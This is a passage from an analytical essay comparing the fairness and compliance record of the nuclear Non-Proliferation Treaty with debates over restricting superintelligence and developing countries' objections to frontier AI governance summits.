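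Tannenwald accepts unequal rules if there is "a principled basis" for the difference, which in the NPT was the grand bargain. She argues that an order meant to transform the world has become one for managing the status quo. In her view, the inequality may last a long time but must eventually end. In 2013 Egypt's ambassador to the UN, Hisham Badr, said that Middle Eastern states felt they had been "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

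Nye's conditions do not solve this problem. He asks the nuclear powers to cut their arsenals "as political conditions permit", but these powers judge when that is, and their own conduct does much to shape those conditions. Other states have good reason to treat a temporary privilege as permanent if its holders decide when it ends.

The unequal treatment can also spread to new subjects. The United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States never to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and supporters of non-proliferation called this a "gold standard" for other countries. Many states without nuclear weapons saw the countries that already had the technology as "pulling up the drawbridge", in Tannenwald's words. South Korea objected in 2013 that Washington let Japan enrich and reprocess but would not let South Korea do so, although both were close allies.

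The remaining objection is that the benefits may not depend on the privilege. In the example, North gains because South abstains and inspectors can check that it does. Abstention and inspection don't require the distant power to have special rights. Tannenwald points out that the treaties on chemical and biological weapons impose the same ban on every party.

Nye's best reply is that some of the benefit depends on someone having nuclear weapons, because American guarantees discourage allies from building their own. States far from any alliance gain indirectly from this. A few hidden bombs would also give a state that cheated more power over disarmed rivals than a few hidden gas shells would. These are good reasons to disarm with care, but they do not justify exempting the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from inspections of their civil plants, or letting Russia and the United States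 each keep thousands of warheads.

### Hypocrisy and the rule itself

Critics often reduce these complaints to the charge that the nuclear powers are hypocrites. That charge can mean that the rule is wrong, that the nuclear powers have no standing to blame others, or that they have broken their side of a bargain and so released the other states from theirs. These claims need different evidence and have different consequences.

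An essay in South Asian Voices attacks the double standard by quoting Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Bass thinks this principle counts against the critics who want a bomb of their own. If lying is wrong, someone else's lies do not entitle you to lie, and Kant wanted to avoid a world in which everyone lied. Mao's government took the demand for consistency to its conclusion when it offered to help Indonesia get the bomb soon after China's first nuclear test.

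Bass also compares the NPT to the rule that only licensed doctors may prescribe morphine. This comparison is weaker because anyone can try to qualify as a doctor, and a bad doctor can lose the licence, but a state cannot change its class under the NPT through its conduct. Bass calls the distribution of nuclear weapons "largely arbitrary". He does better when he asks readers to imagine that the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed each other during the Cuban missile crisis. Nobody would then complain that the superpowers had denied them the same weapons.

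Hypocrisy does not make a rule wrong, and showing that a rule is unfair does not settle how to correct the unfairness. Christopher Ford notes in the Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots Unfairness in Nuclear Weapons Possession* that critics draw opposite conclusions from it. But a hypocritical state's conduct can be evidence that it does not believe its own reasons, which is why Singh's question about deterrence has force.

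The same is true of a leading AI power that is trying to build superintelligence and condemns a rival for doing so. If the danger is that the builders would lose control of the system, the rival's bid is dangerous whoever complains about it, and the leader's own bid is wrong for the same reason. The leader's hypocrisy does not give the rival a right to proceed. But outsiders could fairly ask whether the leader fears the technology or only losing its lead. Nye writes that non-proliferation is not hypocritical if it rests on "an impartial and realistic estimation of risks". By that test, the leader would have to explain why superintelligence would be safer in its hands, using standards that a rival could also meet.

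### Standing to blame

People can lack the right to condemn an act even when what they say about it is true. Philosophers call this right "standing to blame". The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen made the idea prominent in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), which begins with an Israeli ambassador's statement that nothing could justify the deliberate targeting of civilians. Cohen questioned the ambassador's right to condemn such attacks, whether or not the statement was true. He argued that speakers can lose this right either by having done something similar themselves or by sharing responsibility for the act they condemn.

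Both hypocrisy and shared responsibility weaken the nuclear powers' standing to condemn proliferation. A state that relies on nuclear weapons has little standing to condemn another merely for wanting them. Responsibility is harder to assign. Iran enriched uranium to near weapons grade after the United States withdrew from the 2015 agreement, but it still chose to do so. The withdrawal weakens Washington's standing to condemn Iran's conduct without making that conduct acceptable.

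Philosophers disagree about why hypocrites lose their standing to blame others. R. Jay Wallace appeals to the equal standing of persons. Everyone has an interest in avoiding condemnation, but hypocrites protect themselves from it while exposing others to it for the same conduct, and so treat their own interests as more important. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends this kind of explanation against recent critics. Isserow and Klein argue instead that hypocrites undermine their own claim to moral authority. A paper for Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2025) rejects explanations based on authority. It treats blame as part of a conversation through which people build shared responsibilities, and argues that hypocrites misuse that conversation.

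In relations between states, Wallace's explanation fits the complaint best, because critics of the NPT object to being treated as less than equal. It also suggests that a government could recover its standing by judging its own conduct by the standard it applies to others, and then changing that conduct. South Africa can criticise nuclear weapons with more authority than most states because it destroyed its own.

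A person or state can lose the standing to blame others without losing the right to act. A judge who evades taxes can still lawfully sentence a tax evader, although the public has good reason to want another judge. The Security Council keeps its legal powers even though its five permanent members all have nuclear weapons. A state may also protect itself from a threat that it is in no position to condemn. But a state without standing is less credible when it enforces a rule in everyone's name, so the states that keep the rule have a stronger claim to that role.

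A weakness of the argument is that critics can turn it on almost anyone. *Casting the first stone*, a reply to Cohen with the same main title, argues that he had no standing to condemn Israel's condemnation, because his own condemnation was ungrounded and came from anger. If only blameless governments could speak, hardly any would qualify. India, for example, condemned the nuclear powers for decades while keeping its own option to build the bomb.

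A leading AI power that was itself trying to build superintelligence would therefore have no standing to condemn a rival for doing the same. It could still publish evidence of the danger and take lawful steps to defend itself. Condemnation would carry more weight from states that were not trying to build superintelligence, and they could condemn both powers. If the leader's haste had pushed the rival into the race, Cohen's point about shared responsibility would also apply. The leader could best recover its standing by stopping its own attempt first.

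### Broken promises

The claim that a broken promise releases the other side is the most radical, because it would free states without nuclear weapons to build them. It holds only if the NPT is a contract in which each side's duty depends on the other side keeping its promises. Joyner's reading of the treaty gives this claim some support, and Ford's gives it none.

Even on the contract reading, the five's failure to disarm would release other states from less than critics suggest. A state without nuclear weapons makes its promise to its neighbours as well as to the five. In the example, North signed mainly to secure South's restraint. If the distant power fails to disarm, it breaks its promise to both neighbours, but South has done nothing that would free North from its promise to South. Similarly, under international law, when one party seriously breaches a treaty with many members, a state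 that is specially affected may suspend the treaty in its relations with the offender. A state that built a bomb could not limit the suspension to the five in this way, because the bomb would also threaten other states.

A state may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. This is hard to argue about Article VI, because the five already had nuclear weapons when the others joined. A broken exchange more plausibly justifies refusing to give anything further, as Egypt and Brazil do when they decline stricter inspections but stay in the treaty.

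No treaty yet offers countries anything in return for restraint on superintelligence, so a rival could not accuse a leading AI power of breaking such a bargain. That would change if governments copied the NPT and asked countries that are behind in AI to forgo superintelligence in exchange for a share of AI's benefits. If the leaders then withheld that share, the others could claim they were free to try to build it.

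A norm that forbade everyone to bid for superintelligence would not depend on compensation, but a leader could break it more seriously. Unlike the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, a leader that made a secret bid would break the same duty it demanded of its rivals, and would take away the protection for which they had agreed to it. Those rivals would have a stronger case for release from the norm than Article VI has ever given states without nuclear weapons, although a second bid could still add to the danger for everyone else.

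## Do states that think the rules unfair comply less?

Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia have complained for decades that the nuclear order is unjust, yet none of them is building a bomb. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 20 to 25 states to have nuclear weapons before long. The number today is the same as 30 years ago, according to Scheinman (2021), because South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea acquired them. The IAEA's board has found only six of about 190 NPT members in breach of their inspection agreements, and only North Korea has announced that it was leaving the treaty.

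The research is thin, but most of it suggests that a sense of injustice affects what states do, though not whether they build a bomb. Governments that resent the treaty nearly always keep its basic ban, but some of them refuse to do much beyond it.

### How resentment could weaken the treaty

A government may keep a rule it considers legitimate even when it would gain from breaking it. If it decides that the rule serves only other countries, it has less reason to comply beyond self-interest and fear of punishment. Governments also tend to treat others as they are treated, so a broken promise on disarmament may lead them to withhold help with inspections. At home, politicians who want a bomb can present the treaty as a foreign attempt to keep the country weak, and their opponents will find this harder to answer if the nuclear powers are expanding their arsenals. Resentment may also lead a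 government to decline to punish a violator whose bomb would endanger its own people.

Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, summarised the debate for policymakers in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*. He distinguishes a direct link, in which the nuclear powers' conduct prompts another state to seek nuclear weapons, from an indirect one, in which their failure to disarm makes other states less willing to enforce the rules.

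A model by Lee and Nacht (2020), in *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, helps to explain why the indirect link could be serious. A member that complies gets the benefits of membership, such as help with nuclear energy, and bears the cost of having no bomb. One that cheats gets the same benefits and the bomb as well, but faces sanctions and perhaps an attack if inspectors catch it. The benefits of membership are the same in both cases, so they do not affect the choice. Leaving domestic politics aside, cheating pays when:

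value of the bomb > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a government values the bomb at 6 points, the chance of detection is 0.8 and the penalty is 10. The expected penalty is 8, so the government complies. If resentful states apply only half of the sanctions, the expected penalty falls to 4 and the government gains by cheating. It also gains if sanctions are applied in full but it has refused stricter inspections and the chance of detection is only 0.5, because the expected penalty is then 5. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. States that want no bomb themselves can make it easier for another state to build one by failing to apply sanctions fully.

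### Other reasons for restraint

Most governments have reasons unrelated to fairness for doing without nuclear weapons. Many have no enemy that a bomb would deter, and few could afford the programme. Others rely on an ally for protection. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of studies on nuclear policy, report support for the idea that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build weapons. But guarantees cannot explain why Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia have not built them, since none of the three relies on an ally's nuclear weapons.

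According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review Forum 68*, a scholarly round table, recent studies show that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a central aim of American strategy in the Cold War. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, a political scientist, argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that the United States did much of the persuading that led states to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, extend it and accept stricter inspections. In her account, the states most closely tied to the American-led order needed the least persuading. If she is right, the treaty's wide membership does not show that its members think the terms fair.

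Maria Rost Rublee, in *Taking Stock of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, gives more weight to the norm itself. She uses social psychology to separate three kinds of restraint:

- **Persuasion**: a government comes to believe that it should not have the bomb.
- **Social conformity**: it still wants the bomb but also wants the approval that comes with abstaining, or fears the disapproval that comes with building.
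- **Identification**: it follows the example of a state that matters to it.

A government that has been persuaded has little reason to change its mind when the nuclear powers act hypocritically, while one that identifies with the United States might take American contempt for the rules as permission to break them. Rublee applies this distinction to Japan, where the causes are hard to separate because the country also has an American security guarantee and a public that remembers Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

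The treaty's own effect is hard to isolate for a similar reason. A government that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by joining, so its later compliance is little evidence that the treaty restrained it. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 13 statistical studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

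In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve the problem by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matching similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. The yearly probability of seeking nuclear weapons was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members, almost six times as high. The matching cannot be perfect because governments hide their nuclear ambitions, but a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result. CSIS considers the study the best statistical evidence available.

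This makes it likely that the treaty restrains some states that would otherwise be tempted. It does not show whether fairer terms would have restrained more of them, because every member without nuclear weapons joined under the same unequal terms.

### The ultimatum game

Harald Müller, a German political scientist who directed the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, has done the most to bring questions of justice into the study of the NPT. In *Justice from an Interdisciplinary Perspective* (2019), he draws on neuroscience, research on apes and child psychology, but his clearest evidence comes from the ultimatum game.

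In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money, say ten coins, and offers part of it to another, who can accept the split or refuse it and leave both with nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept a single coin, and a first player who expected this would offer no more. In experiments, first players mostly offer 40 to 50 per cent, and second players usually refuse offers below about a third. Researchers found the same broad pattern in societies in Latin America, Africa, Mongolia and Papua New Guinea, although the details varied considerably. People will give up money rather than accept a split they consider insulting.

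Müller uses the same game to introduce his argument in *Justice and the Nonproliferation Regime* (2019). He thinks the finding applies to groups as well as individuals, because people feel injustice on behalf of their families, religions and nations, and governments can mobilise that feeling. He is impatient with colleagues who doubt that groups can share emotions. His evidence is good for crowds, football supporters and experimental teams, but it does not show that a foreign ministry weighs a treaty in the same way.

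States may not behave like the players in these experiments. In the example of North, South and the distant power, the unequal treaty created eight points of gain and gave each neighbour one. Most second players would reject such a share, yet states in roughly that position signed the NPT. This may be because a player who refuses loses a few coins, while a state that rejected the treaty would risk an arms race with its neighbours. Officials also have months to calculate, and they answer to people who would suffer if they refused in anger.

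The most important difference may be that the second player can only accept or refuse the whole offer, whereas a government can accept the main rule and refuse the next request. This lets it express resentment while losing much less. So the game helps explain why a state might turn down stricter inspections even though it would benefit if everyone accepted them.

Müller also describes a bias that makes sincerity hard to judge. People tend to choose whichever principle of justice favours them, and they do so by intuition before they look for reasons. In disputes over nuclear trade, developing countries can appeal to need and exporters to market-based equity, and both can be sincere even though these principles match their interests.

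### Justice claims in negotiations

Müller's institute also studied how the non-proliferation rules have changed since 1970, and his summary for the Hiroshima Report compares two disputes over peaceful nuclear technology. When the United States pressed its allies to accept tighter export controls and stricter inspections, they complained, but the dispute eventually led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement. A similar dispute between Western states and the Non-Aligned Movement ended in near-complete deadlock. Müller attributes the difference to a wider "justice gap" between North and South. He also warns that resentment over disarmament divides the members in a crisis, when they most need to act together.

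The comparison is useful, but it does not show that views about fairness caused the difference. The Western states were allies, most had nuclear industries, and they belonged to the group that wrote the export rules. They would probably have found it easier to agree even if everyone had thought the original terms fair.

Fey, Melamud and Müller, in *Justice and Compliance Behaviour*, propose a more systematic method. Researchers would count the justice claims members make in a treaty's debates, grade breaches by gravity, and test whether the two are related. They illustrate the idea with selected NPT cases in which grievances led to conflict and non-compliance. Because the cases were selected, they can show that this happens but not how often.

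The same three scholars examined an early example in *The Role of Justice in Compliance Behavior* (2014), a case study of Germany. West Germany feared that inspections would burden its nuclear industry but not its British and American competitors. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil plants to inspection as well, and Britain made a similar offer. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. The offers did not remove the basic inequality, but they addressed a specific complaint without greatly burdening the states that made them.

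In *Bargaining over Weapons*, Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman tested the importance of procedural and distributive justice across a larger set of arms-control talks, ten bilateral and ten multilateral. Fair procedure had a strong effect on how effective the bilateral talks were, although about half of those cases accounted for most of it. It had no such effect in the multilateral talks, where distributive justice was associated with more substantial agreements.

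With ten cases on each side, one or two unusual negotiations could change the result. Causation may also run the other way, because parties who already agree on the essentials can more easily treat one another fairly. Still, the multilateral finding fits the history of the NPT. The 1995 conference consulted its critics at length, and their continuing complaints are about what they received.

### Does disarmament win cooperation?

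If unfairness reduces cooperation, progress on disarmament should increase it. Sceptics say disarmament has little to do with non-proliferation. At a congressional hearing on the question, recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nonproliferation and Disarmament*, the chairman, Michael Turner, said non-proliferation concerned other countries' weapons, while disarmament meant giving up America's own. Other critics fear that American cuts would frighten allies into building bombs. Critics also point out that the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals enormously since the Cold War without a noticeable increase in support for stricter rules.

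Knopf, in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, sorts the arguments about whether disarmament by the nuclear powers helps prevent proliferation into five groups: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He finds that no argument holds everywhere. For example, a state that fears only a non-nuclear neighbour may not care what the five recognised nuclear powers do, but Indian leaders cited China's arsenal as a reason for their own. He considers fairness the strongest reason to expect a link, because states that believe the nuclear powers have broken a bargain may refuse to strengthen the treaty even when it is in their interest. On balance, he expects disarmament to help, but only modestly.

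Knopf responds to the point about past cuts by arguing that states without nuclear weapons care less about the number of warheads than about signs that the nuclear powers intend to give them up. That is probably true, but it makes his claim harder to test, because its defenders can always say that a past concession was the wrong kind. He partly avoids this problem by naming the signals in advance, above all American ratification of the test-ban treaty and the thirteen steps of 2000. Neither has happened in full, so his prediction remains largely untested.

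President Obama's 2010 review of nuclear policy, which reduced the role of nuclear weapons in American strategy, provided a partial test. Scott Sagan and Jane Vaynman edited country studies of how other governments responded. They concluded that Washington's attitude to disarmament influenced governments' willingness to support stronger non-proliferation measures, and called progress on disarmament a necessary but not sufficient condition. "Necessary" seems too strong, because South Africa brought the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement into force in September 2002, three months after the United States left the missile-defence treaty that the thirteen steps were supposed to preserve. Nigeria followed in 2007, when relations over disarmament were no better.

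### What resentful states refuse

That stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, is the best place to look for signs that resentment makes states cooperate less, because states that join it take on obligations beyond those in the treaty. The IAEA adopted it in 1997, after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. It gives inspectors access to every part of a country's nuclear fuel cycle and lets them enter buildings at short notice and take samples from undeclared places. Joining is voluntary, and more than 130 states had ratified it by 2020, according to Lee and Nacht.

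Brazil and Egypt are among those that have refused, and they have reasons besides their complaints about disarmament and Israel. In 2004 Brazil denied inspectors a full view of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to protect its design. In 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare some past nuclear experiments. A government with a technology to protect or an awkward history has reason to avoid intrusive inspections even if it has no complaint about fairness.

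Indonesia and Mexico proposed the rival plans in 1995, and Nigeria refused to support making the treaty permanent, yet all three have accepted the Additional Protocol. South Africa has too, while continuing to accuse the five nuclear-weapon states of bad faith. A grievance alone therefore doesn't predict refusal. Refusal seems more likely when a state also has something to lose from inspection, and the grievance then gives it a justification that other governments find hard to dismiss.

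The refusals have still affected the rules for everybody. Müller notes that resentment in the Non-Aligned Movement blocked attempts to make the Additional Protocol obligatory and to agree on a response to withdrawal from the treaty. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology, but for the time being it accepted a regional inspection system as a substitute. This accommodated Argentina and Brazil, which are members of the group and have such a system.

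Resistance to limits on fuel production follows a similar pattern. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale plant. Governments and the IAEA also discussed shared fuel reserves, so that countries would feel less need to enrich their own uranium. In 2009 the IAEA's board approved a Russian reserve by 23 votes to 8, with Brazil, Egypt and South Africa among the opponents. A year later it approved an international fuel bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Neither plan required any country to give up enrichment. The opponents worried that richer states would later use the reserves as a reason to deny them the technology, and Bush's proposal had made that worry reasonable.

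Support for enforcement has been similarly uneven. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and again in June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. A government deciding whether to cheat could fairly conclude from these votes that a third of the board would not condemn it. In February 2006, when the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, Egypt supported the resolution after its sponsors added a reference to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, a small concession on fairness that seems to have won its vote.

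Such votes have several possible explanations. Russia and China protect their own relations with Iran. Some states that abstained in 2025 may have feared that a resolution would ruin the negotiations between Washington and Tehran. Brazil voted against new UN sanctions in 2010 just after helping to negotiate a deal with Iran that the Council disregarded. It then applied the sanctions anyway, as the UN Charter requires, so its objection affected the Council's unity more than trade with Iran.

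Accusations of hypocrisy may also make the public less willing to punish violations. *How Resilient is the Non-proliferation Norm?*, a 2026 commentary by Hultman and Norris of Uppsala University, reports that several surveys and experiments have found that people care about international norms when they judge foreign policy. In Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin's experiments with American respondents, published in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and U.S. Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024), the accused state's usual reply, "what about you?", reduced support for U.S. criticism and sanctions, especially when it mentioned similar and recent American misdeeds. Which country made the accusation mattered little. The experiments measured what Americans said about foreign policy in general, so they do not show how a government would vote on a nuclear violation, but they suggest that a hypocritical state may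 lose some support for enforcement among its own citizens.

Failed Review Conferences are much weaker evidence, although commentators cite them most often. The last three failed over narrower disputes, and in 2022 the non-aligned majority was ready to accept a text that disappointed it. In 2005 the members agreed on nothing of substance. Salander (2010), comparing that meeting to the failed Copenhagen climate conference, blamed national self-interest on all sides and noted that members had different reasons for being disappointed with the treaty. Because the conference works by consensus, one angry government can make it fail, so its failure is little evidence of how many others feel the same.

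### What the evidence cannot settle

Too few states have breached the NPT for statistics to show much about why. The IAEA has found six states in breach, including Iraq and Iran, which had fought each other for eight years, and North Korea, which faced American forces across its border. Resentment of the treaty's terms may have made their leaders' decisions easier to defend, but security and ambition would explain most of the six cases without it.

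Lack of interest in nuclear weapons does not explain every state's compliance. According to *Between Power and Justice*, an article published in 2010, far more states have begun work related to nuclear weapons and later stopped than there are nuclear-weapon states. A government that has ended such a programme knows what it gave up, so its continued compliance with terms it calls unjust is fairly strong evidence that a state can object to rules for a long time and still follow them.

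Equal rules do not guarantee that states will stay in a treaty either. The Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel mines for every member, but in 2025 Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew, citing the danger in their region. Russia had never joined. Hultman and Norris, who discuss these withdrawals, also note that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, has indicated that his country might consider nuclear weapons of its own. Poland is an American ally and has not led the complaints about nuclear injustice. Fear of a neighbour, together with doubt about an ally, may now threaten the NPT more than resentment in the Global South does.

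A government can also complain of injustice to hide a decision it has already made for other reasons. Indian officials privately recommended this tactic in 1968. A better test would look for cases in which a government complains even though doing so harms its interests, or changes its conduct after getting what it asked for. Egypt's vote in 2006 and West Germany's acceptance of inspections come closest to the second kind. Both governments may have had other reasons to agree, so these cases are supporting evidence rather than proof.

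Some scholars expect the damage to come later. Carnegie (2012), which hosted Müller, described a widening gap between non-aligned and nuclear-weapon states that threatened to stall many non-proliferation initiatives. As negotiations on the 2017 ban treaty approached, Müller wrote in *The Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty in Jeopardy?* that frustration had reached "boiling point" and that the NPT might erode or even collapse. In 2020 Lee and Nacht predicted that more states might break the NPT's rules or leave, though it has kept its members so far.

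The warnings could still be right despite that record, because support can weaken for years before any state leaves. But they give no date, so testing them requires some other sign. Research cited by Hultman and Norris suggests that norms decay when states challenge them and others fail to enforce them. If so, the abstentions over Iran deserve more attention than speeches at Review Conferences. A growing number of abstentions in clear cases of cheating would support Müller's fear, while steady majorities would count against it.

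### What could carry over to AI

A norm against building superintelligence would depend more than the NPT does on the kinds of duties that resentful states refuse. A country can keep its basic nuclear promise by doing nothing, and inspectors can check that it has by measuring uranium and plutonium. Software cannot be measured this way, so governments might have to report large computing centres, trace the resale of specialised chips, share intelligence and refuse to host companies fleeing stricter rules elsewhere. These duties resemble those involved in the Additional Protocol and sanctions enforcement. A country with no hope of building superintelligence could obey the ban and still make it useless by neglecting these tasks.

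Some of the nuclear evidence applies poorly to superintelligence. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate depends on a treaty with inspectors and physical materials, so it cannot be used to predict how many attempts to build superintelligence a norm would prevent. Most states also had little use for a bomb, whereas nearly all of them want AI for their economies. Extra duties would therefore affect something they value, as inspections affected Brazil's centrifuges, and states that complained of unfairness would more often have a commercial interest in refusing.

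The ultimatum game may fit AI better than it fits the NPT. A state that rejected the NPT risked living beside a nuclear-armed neighbour. A country that doubted the danger of superintelligence would think it had little to lose by refusing poor terms from the leading AI powers, while those powers could lose help they needed. That country would behave much like the second player who turns down two coins out of ten. A government convinced that superintelligence could escape human control would have more reason to accept a bad offer, because refusing would endanger its own people too.

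## What do developing countries object to in the governance of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build them, nearly all American or Chinese, and no treaty limits what they may build. Since 2023 governments have discussed how to govern these models at summits and, more recently, at the United Nations. Developing countries complain about these talks much as India complained about the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1967, but most began from a weaker position. The eight non-aligned members of the committee that negotiated the NPT could propose changes to the text, whereas only a few developing countries were present when governments agreed on the first documents about frontier AI.

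### Who was in the room

Governments have met on AI in very different combinations:

| Meeting | Who took part | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and India but not Russia | A declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and agreement that states would test new models before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration; Brazil, China, India and South Africa did not | A call for a network of government safety institutes, and voluntary commitments from 16 companies |
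| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; Britain and the United States refused to sign | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, with China, Russia and the United States among the signatories | A voluntary declaration on spreading the benefits of AI |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Open to every UN member | A first discussion |
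| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai, July 2026 | 29 founding signatories, and 38 by November | A new organisation based in Shanghai |
| UN Security Council, September 2026 | Governments and the heads of leading AI companies | Appeals for cooperation |
| US–China dialogue, from September 2026 | Two governments | A channel for reporting AI incidents, and talks on risk |

The counts for the four summits come from Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the Indian branch of the Carnegie Endowment. The Bletchley meeting focused on existential risk, the danger that AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes to test models. The Seoul declaration had the narrowest support, and Singapore is the only one of its ten countries that belongs to the Non-Aligned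 Movement. Ministers from a wider group, including India, endorsed a separate statement the next day.

At the Paris summit, the agenda widened to include sustainability, human rights and access to technology. Britain and the United States did not sign the summit's statement. The British government thought it was unclear about global governance and too weak on national security. The American vice president, J.D. Vance, complained that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation. Both governments signed the New Delhi statement a year later. India, the first host from the Global South, had shifted the discussion towards how countries that do not build frontier models could use them in farming, health care and schools.

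In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Cai and Guan (2026) record in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Any government can discuss rules there, but the Dialogue cannot adopt binding ones.

At the UN debate that September, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate. His figures appear in a Reuters report published by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

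### A seat when the rules are drafted

Developing countries complain most often that others write the rules. At the Security Council session where Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that her side could not accept being "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She added that they should not simply receive standards they had not properly helped to create. Rahman asked who designs the technology, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm.

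The figure behind this complaint comes from a UN advisory body that examined seven major international initiatives on AI governance in 2024. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of the seven. Only the large, rich democracies of the G7 took part in all of them. ECNS (2026), a Chinese news service, cites the figure of 118 in an opinion piece. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who was the advisory body's principal researcher, repeats the contrast in *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026).

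Some of the seven initiatives in the count came from clubs such as the G7 and the OECD, where outsiders could not take part in drafting. The count also left out UN resolutions, which every member can vote on, and it is out of date. If 118 states had joined none of the seven, 75 had joined at least one, so at least 17 of the 92 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration must have been newcomers. But about a hundred UN members have not endorsed that declaration either, and later meetings took their vocabulary from the documents of 2023 and 2024.

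A seat also helps less than the complaint implies. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. A delegation without expertise in these areas can object to a proposal but cannot check what developers tell it. Cai and Guan conclude that inclusion depends on "capability provision" rather than "seats at the table", meaning help with evaluating models, building datasets and gaining access to computing power. The nuclear record supports them. In 1995 nearly every party to the NPT had a seat at the conference that made the treaty permanent, but the treaty's critics still failed to obtain commitments they could enforce.

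### Extreme risks and present harms

Some critics think the early summits focused on the wrong dangers. In the ECNS article, two Shanghai academics, Hao Shinan and Liu Jiaqi, argue that most of the Global South sees AI mainly as an opportunity, and needs affordable computing power and trained people more than restrictions. Southern campaigners are harsher. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two civil-society coalitions told the UN Dialogue that the many AI summits had failed to deal with the industry's exploitation of poorer countries, through both the degrading work of preparing training data and the industry's use of minerals, land, energy and water.

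Segun and colleagues, more than twenty researchers and practitioners mostly at African institutions, take a different view. They hold that the risks of frontier models are universal, but they expect some of these risks to harm African countries more because those countries have fewer resources and weaker institutions. One of the group, Cecil Abungu, had already co-written the 2024 paper *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*.

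They do not ask African governments to choose between present and future dangers. Their examples are mostly recent: altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election, deepfakes and machine-written hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war, and a group that used ChatGPT to write political comments before a presidential election in Ghana. They also worry that the experts' focus on technical safety could push job losses and other social effects off the agenda.

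The disagreement is therefore partly about priorities. A government can believe that AI might escape human control and still think that diplomats should spend more time on elections and jobs. Some measures would address both concerns. Segun and colleagues want an African AI safety institute and an early-warning system that tests models in more than 25 African languages. Such tests could find a model that gives instructions for making a weapon when asked in Hausa, as well as one that invents election results.

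India has taken a middle position. As summit host, it left the word "safety" out of the declaration, but a summit working group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tests and evaluations for countries in the Global South. Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, promised to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages. These measures mainly concern whether AI works reliably for its users and would do little about an attempt to build superintelligence.

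The objection that extreme risk crowds out everything else was fair in 2023 and 2024, but it applies much less to the Paris and New Delhi summits, where development and access dominated. The earlier emphasis still causes a problem, because a government that sees catastrophe as a rich country's worry has little reason to spend money on preventing it.

### Rules that burden latecomers

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how rules written for rich countries can affect poorer ones without any treaty. The EU's AI Act has influence abroad because firms that want European customers often follow European rules everywhere, and other governments copy laws that already exist. Critics of this "Brussels effect" say that such rules fit badly in countries with different markets and social norms and few officials to enforce them.

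The African Union's 2024 AI strategy attempts an alternative. It groups risks by what they threaten, whereas the EU sorts AI systems by how dangerous their uses are. One category covers environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' water use, and another covers risks to African values, such as the loss of local knowledge. The strategy does not bind the union's 55 members, and only about 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies of their own by July 2025.

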